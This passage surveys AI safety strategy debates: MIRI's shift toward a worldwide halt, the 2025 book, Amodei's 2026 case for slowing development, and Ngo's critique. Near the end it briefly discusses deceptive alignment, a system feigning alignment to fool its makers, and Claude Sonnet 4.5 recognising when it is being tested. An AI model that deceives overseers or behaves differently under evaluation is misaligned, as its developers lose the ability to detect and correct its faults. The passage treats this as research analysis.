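MIRI kept most of its premises but changed its mind about governments. *AGI Ruin* had already allowed for one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software, and MIRI now wanted to bring about something close to it. If alignment will not succeed in time and no safe company can carry out a pivotal act, a halt is the main option left, even if it is unlikely. The change therefore gives no independent reason to think governance will work.

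The halt would also have to be long. According to a footnote to the announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should become smarter, for example by copying minds into computers, before attempting alignment. Several readers thought such technology was decades away. One feared that a person whose mind ran at superhuman speed for millions of subjective years could destroy everyone by accident. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

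Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, they take much the same view as Grace. They argue that governments already restrict medicines, housing and nuclear power, often far too much, and that it would be absurd to restrict useful things but not AI. By contrast, Soares had said flatly in 2022 that governments could not be brought to coordinate.

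### Technical work first, in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who still put technical work first have also moved towards governance, but usually to give alignment research more time near the frontier. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* earlier described aligning superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem that would become easier to study as models became more capable. Amodei's argument in September 2026 that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023 follows from that view. He wants to slow development rather than halt it, partly because his researchers need advanced models to study.

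Richard Ngo thinks the field has shifted too far toward governance and has largely given up on solving misalignment. If he is right, a delay will achieve much less than Amodei expects, because few people will spend it on the hardest part of the problem. Soares made a similar complaint in 2022, before he and Yudkowsky began appealing to the public.

MIRI and Amodei disagree chiefly about whether people can learn to align dangerous systems by studying less dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubted it because some problems, such as a system pretending to be aligned to deceive its makers, appear only when a system becomes very capable. He argued that if problems appear in sequence and this one arises about midway, roughly half of the others will first appear in systems that may already be hiding them.

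Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests is some evidence for each side. Anthropic found the problem and measured its effect in a model it could still study safely, which is how Amodei hopes the work will go. But the model's ordinary test results had not revealed the problem to the researchers.
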